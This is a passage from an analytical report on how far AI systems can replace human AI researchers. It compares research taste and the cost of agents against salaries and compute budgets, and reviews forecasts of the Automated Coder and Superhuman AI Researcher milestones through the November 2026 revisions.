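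Models were also worse than the experts at deciding which results to trust. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A company that relied on the model might build on many apparent improvements that were only due to chance.

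Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to expect anyone to invent something new.

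### Testing AI's ideas against researchers' ideas

An idea that reviewers rate highly can prove disappointing when someone tries it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two studies by Si and colleagues. In the first, reviewers rated AI's ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, by 5.64 to 4.84. In the second, people carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, spending about 100 hours on each, and reviewers assessed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *IdeaTaste* that the AI ideas' early advantage narrowed.

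AI's ideas did better in a test from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results.

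For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The contest favored the agents because the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea produced an improvement without damaging the model's general abilities. If the researchers had seen those results, they could have revised their ideas, as the agents did.

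A second comparison avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so the human ideas gave the agents no measurable advantage.

The agents still relied on earlier human work. People had picked the problems and validated the benchmarks, and the agents began by surveying published research. When Chen and colleagues removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement, down from 29%, though this was only one run. On the same problem, 98% of the agents' methods used one basic approach that built on an earlier paper. That worked well for a familiar problem, but agents would have less published research to build on for a new one.

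### Choosing what to work on

There is much less evidence about how well AI chooses problems, and most of it comes from proposals that nobody has carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and almost every model was statistically hard to distinguish from that. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, although it roughly matched the experts on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, so being good at designing experiments evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about proposals.

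But researchers' judgements are an unreliable standard. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement by keeping only the pairs with a clear difference in scores and only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion. An AI could also agree with researchers and still be wrong about which project would succeed.

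Zhong and colleagues used researchers' actual choices instead. They gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as often as the papers matched one another. The models often found the same problems as researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

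A proposal could match no human paper because it was original. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review a selection of proposals without knowing who had written them, and the ones that matched no human paper did worst. The tested models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models might come closer. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap, which suggests that a company couldn't make up for a model's poor taste just by asking for more ideas.

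AI proposals may also be too conventional. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that 78.4% of AI ideas combined elements of earlier papers, a higher share than among the corresponding human ideas. This is a weakness only if good research needs more than such combinations, and Jaffe and Sherburn's experts also relied mostly on them.

### Whether more experiments can replace taste

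Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that it may not need to. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. They choose what to work on next from the faults they find, so a system that was good at finding and fixing faults could keep making progress without much taste in choosing problems. Clark accepts that progress would be slower than with new insights.

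Anthropic adds that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. That is a good argument for a large uplift, but research in that scenario would still stop if the people left.

The opposing argument starts from the shortage of compute, which means agents can produce ideas much faster than a company can test them. Anthropic already has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. *rTaste* (2026) points out that an agent can run every experiment correctly and still waste a limited budget if it chooses experiments with predictable outcomes or is confidently wrong about what they will show. In its tests, a model acting as a team of researchers did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than the same model acting as one researcher.

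Much depends on whether cheap experiments can identify the ideas worth testing at full scale. Suppose 5% of ideas work and a company can afford 100 full-scale experiments. It could run all 100, or it could spend half its budget on small tests of 5,000 ideas, each costing a hundredth as much as a full-scale experiment, and the other half on 50 full-scale experiments on ideas that passed.

| How the company chooses ideas | Full-scale experiments | Successes |
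|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 5 |
| A researcher who is right one time in five | 100 | 20 |
| Small tests that are always right | 50 | 50 |
| Small tests that pass 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones | 50 | About 9 |
| Small tests that are no better than chance | 50 | 2 or 3 |

If a test passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, more than four-fifths of the ideas that pass are still bad, because bad ideas are so common. To match the researcher, the test would have to pass only about 6% of bad ideas. The researcher could use small tests too, and would then do better than the table shows.

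Brute experimentation therefore works best where small tests reliably predict results on larger models. Chen and colleagues' methods held up on larger models, but these were still far smaller than the ones AI companies sell. The technique from Anthropic's April experiment did not transfer cleanly to commercial-size models. The argument from incremental progress is convincing for problems with a clear score and cheap experiments, but the case for taste looks stronger for expensive training runs.

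A company could test this by giving two groups the same agents and the same chips. Researchers would choose the experiments in one group and agents would choose them in the other. The company would repeat the comparison with increasingly expensive experiments, and judge both groups by how much they improved a full-size model:

- **If brute experimentation can replace taste,** the agents will often choose worse experiments than the researchers but make up for it by running many small ones, and their improvements will hold at full size.
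- **If choosing experiments is the scarce skill,** the researchers' group will pull further ahead as experiments become more expensive and each group can afford fewer of them.
- **If AI has acquired taste,** the agents will choose as well as the researchers even when they can afford only a few experiments.

The agents would also have to choose their own problems, which neither Jaffe and Sherburn nor Chen and colleagues asked them to do.

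## Comparing the cost of AI and human researchers

Agents that could choose and run experiments as well as people might still be too expensive to use. If a system matched a good researcher at everything but needed $10 million of compute a year, research could go on without people, but a company that could get the same work from a person for $500,000 would hire the person.

Adequacy depends only on what AI can do, while the Automated Coder milestone and the replacement tests in Google's and Anthropic's safety policies also depend on its price. Price also affects parity and the 25% criterion, although neither has a cost condition, because a company has a limited number of chips. If each AI researcher needs many chips, the company can run only a few AI researchers and won't get much done without people.

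### What researchers spend on agents

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices it charges customers. In late March the figure was $14, according to the investor Tunguz. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them more hesitantly.

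The table converts these figures to a year of 250 eight-hour days. OpenAI didn't publish its researchers' pay alongside them, so the table uses two hourly rates for skilled engineers. Ord uses $120 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, and METR's estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun works out to $150. Researchers at leading AI companies probably earn more.

| | Per working day | Per year |
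|---|---|---|
| Agents of the median OpenAI researcher | $600 | $150,000 |
| Engineer at $120 an hour | $960 | $240,000 |
| Engineer at $150 an hour | $1,200 | $300,000 |
| Agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile | $7,000 | $1.75 million |

The median researcher's agents cost less than an engineer, while a heavy user's agents cost as much as seven engineers. But OpenAI pays for these agents on top of researchers' salaries, so the figures show what it will spend to help a researcher, and replacing one might cost much more. If agents at $1.75 million a year replaced researchers one for one, they would fall within Anthropic's limit of five times the human cost for researchers who cost at least $350,000 a year, but would meet Google's condition of roughly equal cost only for those who cost nearly $1.75 million.

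We can also estimate a minimum cost per agent-hour. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% use at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. OpenAI's agents run for 24.8 hours per human working day, so each hour costs at least about $38. Anthropic's April experiment, in which agents studied how weak models could supervise strong ones, cost less, at about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 an hour.

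Both figures are below $120, but the agents cost more in total. The two researchers who tackled the same problem spent about 80 hours on it, which would have cost $9,600 at $120 an hour, roughly half the agents' bill. The agents closed more of the gap, however, at a cost of about $190 per percentage point, compared with about $420 for the researchers.

Even that comparison is rough. Anthropic doesn't separate the cost of the agents from the cost of the experiments they ran, and the $9,600 leaves out any compute the researchers used. The $18,000 also excludes the time people spent choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric.

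### The cost of a result the company can use

An hourly price covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and someone has to tell them apart. The cost of a usable result is:

Cost per accepted result = (a + c) ÷ p

Here a is the cost of running an agent for one attempt, c is the cost of checking it, and p is the share of attempts that pass the check. If one attempt in four passes, the company pays for four attempts and four checks, on average, to get one result.

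Suppose a task would take an engineer a day and cost $960. An agent attempts it for $40, an engineer spends an hour checking each attempt for $120, and 35% of attempts pass, which is the success rate OpenAI reported in October for unassisted agents on tasks of four to eight hours. Each accepted result then costs $160 ÷ 0.35, or $457. Using the agent saves about half the money, although a single unchecked attempt costs only 1/24 as much as the engineer's day.

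| Change to the example | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|
| None | $457 |
| Inference becomes 13 times cheaper | $352 |
| 70% of attempts pass | $229 |
| Checking takes 15 minutes | $200 |
| All three | $47 |

Cheaper inference saves the least here because checking the agent's work already costs three times as much as running the agent. A company could have another agent do the checking, but it would then depend on that agent to catch mistakes.

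The formula assumes that an agent will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, but agents fail some tasks on every attempt. A more cautious company would give the agent one attempt and pass the failures to an engineer. The average cost would then be $160 + 0.65 × $960 = $784, a saving of 18%, and the company would still need the engineer.

Mistakes that pass the check can cost far more than the work. If one accepted result in 200 led the company to waste a $1 million training run, these mistakes would add $5,000 to the average cost of an accepted result. People make such mistakes too, so the comparison would depend much more on whether AI or human researchers made them more often than on the price of inference.

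Running the agents also costs OpenAI less than its list prices. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025 to earn $4.5 billion in revenue, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's ratio were the same, the median OpenAI researcher's agents would cost $90,000 a year instead of $150,000, and the heavy user's $1.05 million instead of $1.75 million. OpenAI's margins may be different, and Anthropic's may have changed since 2025.

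But the list price is the better measure if OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers. In June 2026, Epoch AI described an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand was growing about tenfold. In such a shortage, a researcher who uses $600 of inference at list price costs the company close to $600 in lost sales.

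### Falling prices and rising bills

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

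At these rates, a high price would delay the replacement of researchers without preventing it. If AI can do the work at r times the cost of a person, the company will pay up to m times that cost, and the price falls f-fold each year, then:

Delay in years = ln(r ÷ m) ÷ ln(f)

| AI's cost at first | Price fall per year | Delay until equal cost | Delay until five times human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
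| 10 times a person's | 13-fold | 0.9 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 times | 3.23-fold | 2.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 times | 3.23-fold | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |

These delay estimates assume that long research projects get cheaper as fast as benchmark questions do, which nobody has shown. They also leave out the cost of human checking, which doesn't fall with the price of inference.

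Although AI has become cheaper, spending has risen because people use it for much more work. The median OpenAI researcher's daily AI bill grew more than fortyfold in under five months. Agents also use far more inference than chatbots. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes total spending climbing across the industry even as compute gets cheaper.

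Spending more on AI because it does more work doesn't make it less competitive with people. But the same amount of work might also be getting more expensive, because each new model completes longer tasks partly by using more inference. Ord investigated this in December 2025 using a METR chart of how models' time horizons grow with the amount spent on each task. He divided the cost of a task by the time it takes a human, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with an engineer's $120.

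Models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical task lengths, but much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5's hourly cost rose from about $13 on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 on 90-minute tasks, half of which it would fail. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would mean that METR's trend showed what was possible well before it was affordable. But the data covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of an older, expensive model. Ord thought the true costs of these models might be several times lower.

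METR's records of individual runs, including runs by newer models, suggest the opposite. When models succeeded at tasks near their 50% horizon, inference typically cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, and this share was no higher for newer models. Ord's method gives larger figures because it uses the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon, which has to cover occasional successes on much longer tasks. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while reaching a horizon of that length required a budget of more than $10 per task. Horizons kept doubling about every three months even when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost.

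The individual runs are better evidence of what typical tasks cost, because they don't combine the cost of one task with the length of another. They may still understate AI's cost, since the tasks that agents complete are probably cheaper than others of the same length.

At 3% of a person's price, an agent could fail 32 times out of 33 and still cost no more than the person, if we count only inference. With a 16-hour horizon and the constant failure rate that Ord originally proposed, its success rate would fall to about 1 in 33 on tasks of about 80 hours. But someone would have to check all 33 attempts. If each check took two and a half hours, the checking alone would take longer than doing the task by hand.

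### The experiments that agents displace

Unlike people, agents run on chips that a company could use for experiments. When the company can't easily get more chips, the main thing it gives up by running an agent is the research it could have done with the agent's chips.

Suppose a team has $1 million of chip time, and each experiment needs $10,000 of it for training. An engineer paid $120 an hour spends a week on each experiment, which costs $4,800 in wages. If AI agents do the engineer's work instead, their inference uses some of the same chip time.

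| Who designs and runs the experiments | Experiments | Total cost | Cost per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | $1.48 million | $14,800 |
| Agents at $500 per experiment | 95 | $1 million | $10,500 |
| Agents at $2,500 | 80 | $1 million | $12,500 |
| Agents at $10,000 | 50 | $1 million | $20,000 |

Agents at $2,500 cost about half as much as the engineers and make each experiment cheaper, so a company that could buy more chips at the same price would choose the agents. With a fixed supply of chips, the agents save $480,000 in wages, but the company runs 20 fewer experiments, which is a saving of $24,000 for each experiment lost. If another experiment is worth more than $24,000 to the company, it should keep the engineers.

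This comparison treats every experiment as equally useful. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a compute multiplier of 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, which would make 80 experiments designed by agents worth about 184 designed by people. An earlier model managed 0.54 without seeing its scores, which would make the 80 experiments worth about 43. How well the agents choose experiments matters much more than what the agents cost.

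Anthropic's accounts suggest that extra chips are expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that compute it rents at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which was one of the main reasons it went from an operating profit to a loss. If running more agents meant renting more of these chips, the company should count the agents' compute at that higher price, not at its average cost. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

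Agents might still need only a small part of a company's chips. Assuming large gains in efficiency, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superhuman AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. Even at the low end, a company with 1% of those chips could run 330,000 agents, so a shortage of agents looks less likely than a shortage of chips to test their ideas.

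Agents also need less computing power relative to experiments than they used to. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If experiments depend on raw computing capacity, an hour of agent work at the end of that year took a little over half as much computing power away from experiments as it did at the start.

Outsiders could follow the trade-off if companies reported how they divided their compute. Chan and colleagues propose separate figures for training, experiments, internal use of agents and serving customers. An increase in compute for internal agents, especially relative to what customers use, could be a sign of automation. But the number of agents could grow greatly without changing their share of compute. For example, if each agent needed one-thirteenth as much compute, the company could run 13 times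 as many with the same share.

### Salaries beside compute budgets

If salaries are a small part of what research costs, a company has little reason to replace its researchers to save money. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending in 2025 covers Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full year | $4.1 billion | Less than $2.9 billion |
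| MiniMax, January to September | $142 million | $48 million |
| Z.ai, January to June | $183 million | $72 million |

Anthropic's figure for staff is an upper limit because it includes every cost other than compute. The figures also cover all employees, not just researchers. At MiniMax and Z.ai, research compute cost about three times as much as all staff, when AI could do far less research alone. A large share of spending on compute is therefore poor evidence that AI has taken over the research.

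Compute budgets have grown a lot since then. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion on compute that year. Much of that compute serves customers. Still, if a company with a $40 billion compute budget employed 2,000 researchers at $1 million each, dismissing them all would save $2 billion, which would pay for less than three weeks of compute.

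How well researchers use the chips matters more than what they earn. A researcher who earns $1 million a year and keeps 2,000 chips busy all year, at $2 per chip-hour, uses $35 million of compute. If an AI replacement cost nothing to run but wasted 5% more of the chip time, the company would lose $1.75 million of compute to save $1 million in salary. Replacing the researcher with an AI that used the chips 5% better would be worthwhile even if the AI cost $2.5 million a year, as long as that figure included the value of the experiments displaced by running it.

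So wages are unlikely to determine when a leading company stops needing researchers. Compute could still be the limiting factor for a while, if the first AI systems able to replace researchers used so much inference that too little compute was left for the experiments they were supposed to run. Such systems might reach adequacy but fall short of parity until they became cheaper to run.

Organisations with less compute have more to gain from saving on wages. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some have already cut back on AI because of the bills. A university group might spend $1 million a year on salaries and $200,000 on compute. If AI could do the researchers' work for half the money, the group could spend the $500,000 it saved on compute and have three and a half times as much for experiments. The company with 2,000 researchers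 could buy only 2.5% more compute by halving its labour costs.

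## Forecasting when people will no longer be needed

Even if AI could at first match researchers only at a hundred times their cost, the expense would probably delay their replacement by less than four years, because prices are falling. Forecasters mostly set price aside and ask when AI will be able to do the work. They choose something they can measure, extend its trend, and decide what value would mean that AI had reached the threshold. This last step is usually the least certain, because no AI company has ever run without people.

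### Extending the trend in time horizons

The AI Futures Project released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI for coding, in four steps:

1. Measure how AI's time horizon has grown with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
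2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success.
3. Extend the trend to find how much effective compute would produce that horizon.
4. Project when the leading company will have that much, given the likely growth in chips and staff and the help that AI itself gives to research.

Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The horizon of new models had kept growing faster than either forecaster expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

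A simplified version of the calculation makes the main uncertainty easier to see. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the 80% horizon had reached 3 hours by April 2026. From there it takes 9.4 doublings to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, and 11 to reach three years. If the first doubling takes four months, the dates are:

| Later doublings | One year of work required | Three years required |
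|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the one before | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| All take four months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| Each takes 10% more time than the one before | February 2031 | June 2032 |

In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so tripling the required horizon adds only two months. The shape of the trend matters much more than the requirement, and a few years of data aren't enough to determine that shape. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa makes this complaint about the full model. Changing the one parameter that controls whether doublings get easier can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

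It is also unclear whether any time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, because METR's tasks leave out part of an engineer's job. The forecasters accept both criticisms, and by August they had found a measure they preferred.

### Extending the trend in uplift

The August update, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives most weight to coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and suppose that it keeps doubling at a constant rate:

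Months until Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for the present uplift (u), 20 for the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone (U), and 5 months for the doubling time (D). These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to a date of May 2028.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgment he respects, think uplift has grown more slowly. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the growth rate may still be roughly right. But Anthropic asked different people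 each time, so some of the rise may be due to the change in respondents.

#### Where the figure of 20 comes from

Nobody has measured the uplift that an Automated Coder would give. The AI Futures Project estimates it with its full model, which uses today's uplift, its growth rate and an assumed spread of difficulty among coding tasks. The model finds the level of ability at which a company would rather have only AIs than only human engineers, and calculates the uplift at that level. In the median case, the uplift is 32. The forecasters lowered it to 20 because the model doesn't account for using AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people.

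The formula uses a logarithm, so the date is not very sensitive to this choice. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time.

| Change | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 10 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 40 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
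| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | March 2030 |

Halving or doubling the figure of 20 moves the date by only about five months, while doubling the doubling time moves it by 21 months. The date also depends heavily on the present uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's trial of open-source developers, as roughly a lower bound for that uplift.

Uplift could reach 20 while engineers are still needed, which is a bigger problem than whether the right figure is 10 or 40. AI that instantly did 95% of the coding and none of the rest would give an uplift of 20, but a company with that AI would not lay off its engineers. The full model rules this case out by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off slightly above 100%, so AI can do every task at some finite level of ability. The forecasters think it unrealistic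 that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever. They are probably right, but people could stay better at a few of them for years after uplift passed 20.

#### Revenue and the pace of events

The August update also uses revenue to make its forecast. Leading companies' annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship, allow for slower growth, and guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how many chips serve customers, and it's a very indirect sign that engineers have become unnecessary.

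Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. The forecasters tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, but they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

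Kokotajlo also compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped write. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%. These averages include measures such as data-centre construction, and in August uplift was much further behind the scenario than the other measures. A forecast of when engineers become unnecessary should probably give that lag more weight than the average does.

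After adjusting for what the models leave out, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder, on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

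The forecasters almost agree on how soon it could happen. Their medians differ by about two years and their late dates by forty.

### METR's model of 99% automation

Kwa built the February 2026 model in about 15 hours as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters in place of 33. It doesn't use time horizons. It forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, with two equations:

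Growth of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is compute and L is human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. The higher β is, the harder it gets to find further improvements. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do 99% of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour.

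The second equation turns better AI into more automation. C × S is effective compute, E is the amount at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is how quickly automation follows from better AI. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 | 25 to 50%, an uplift of 1.33 to 2 |
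| Growth in effective compute that raises this share from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Human labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the contribution to research | 12 to 35% |

We can approximate the forecast by hand. If AI could do 37.5% of tasks in January 2026, f ÷ (1 − f) was 0.6 then and will be 99 at 99% automation, which is 165 times as large. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow by 165^2.85, or about two million-fold. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), and at that rate reaching 99% automation would take 5.7 years, until September 2031.

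The median date in Kwa's simulations is in 2032. The simulations include slower growth in compute and staff after 2029 and ideas getting harder to find, both of which delay the date. They also include AI speeding up its own development, which brings the date forward.

The results depend most on v and β. In the hand calculation, the fast end of Kwa's range for v gives January 2029 and the slow end gives mid-2034. Even with β at 0.9, the simulations reach 99% around 2034. Labour's share makes little difference, because automation multiplies labour while chip purchases multiply compute, so progress is fast whichever counts for more. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or all of the following happen: compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out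 of new ways to turn spending into better models.

However, this model's forecast for 99% automation gives a date for an uplift of 100, not for when people can leave. Kwa cautiously assumed that AI approaches 100% automation without ever reaching it. If L is zero, the first equation gives no growth, so research stops whenever people leave, even in 2035, when most simulations have research output at 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

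### Forecasts from judgement and company targets

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, used judgement rather than a formula to estimate when research could continue without people. In April, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been shocked to learn it had already happened. That puts adequacy at around 2028 and, with the gaps Cotra expects between milestones, parity at around 2030 and supremacy at around 2031.

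At parity, a company would in effect have millions of researchers where it now has thousands. Cotra expects the gap between parity and supremacy to be short because those millions would improve AI further, so quickly that people would soon become a hindrance. If a shortage of compute kept them from achieving much, supremacy could come much later.

Jack Clark of Anthropic estimates a 60% chance that AI research will be possible with no human involvement by the end of 2028. This is a much stronger claim than predicting the Automated Coder in 2028, because it covers choosing what to research as well as writing the code. Clark is this confident partly because he argues that a system good at finding and fixing faults might need little research taste.

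OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for a supervised AI researcher but attaches no probability to that date. In June 2026 it wrote of people and AI working in tandem, which is consistent with supervision. OpenAI could therefore meet its target and still need its researchers.

### The revisions of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, changed many forecasts within days. METR's figures imply that AI alone had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

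Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the three sets.

They now forecast a further milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

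Like parity, the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone compares AIs alone with people alone, so a company could reach it and still make much less progress if it dismissed its human researchers.

The forecasters tried several methods:

| Method | Date of Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the old model that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
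| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing. It comes from keeping only the rare model runs in which AI had already become very good at research. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates got later. The present was so unlikely under the model that the model may be wrong. The forecasters looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

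The method based on Anthropic's ratings also assumes that the last steps will be no harder than the earlier ones. A similar calculation by Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz quotes, projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But in August 2026 none of the work was at the level where AI needs no supervision, so there was no trend at that level to extend.

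Most of the revision depends on METR's estimate. If we use the acceleration of 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers' models, and credit AI with 80% of the increase, as METR did, AI's part is:

1 + 0.8 × (1.4 − 1) = 1.32

That is just above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. It would hardly justify moving a forecast by a year. The redacted evidence may well support the higher figure, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge which is best.

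Cotra went further than the AI Futures Project in one respect, pointing out that if the acceleration compounds, with faster researchers building better AI that makes them faster still, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On that path, the dates Cotra gave in April for parity and supremacy would be far too late.

### Reasons to expect later dates

Several people who took the November evidence seriously still give later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The measurements are noisy, and when progress is accelerating, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can greatly change the forecast date.

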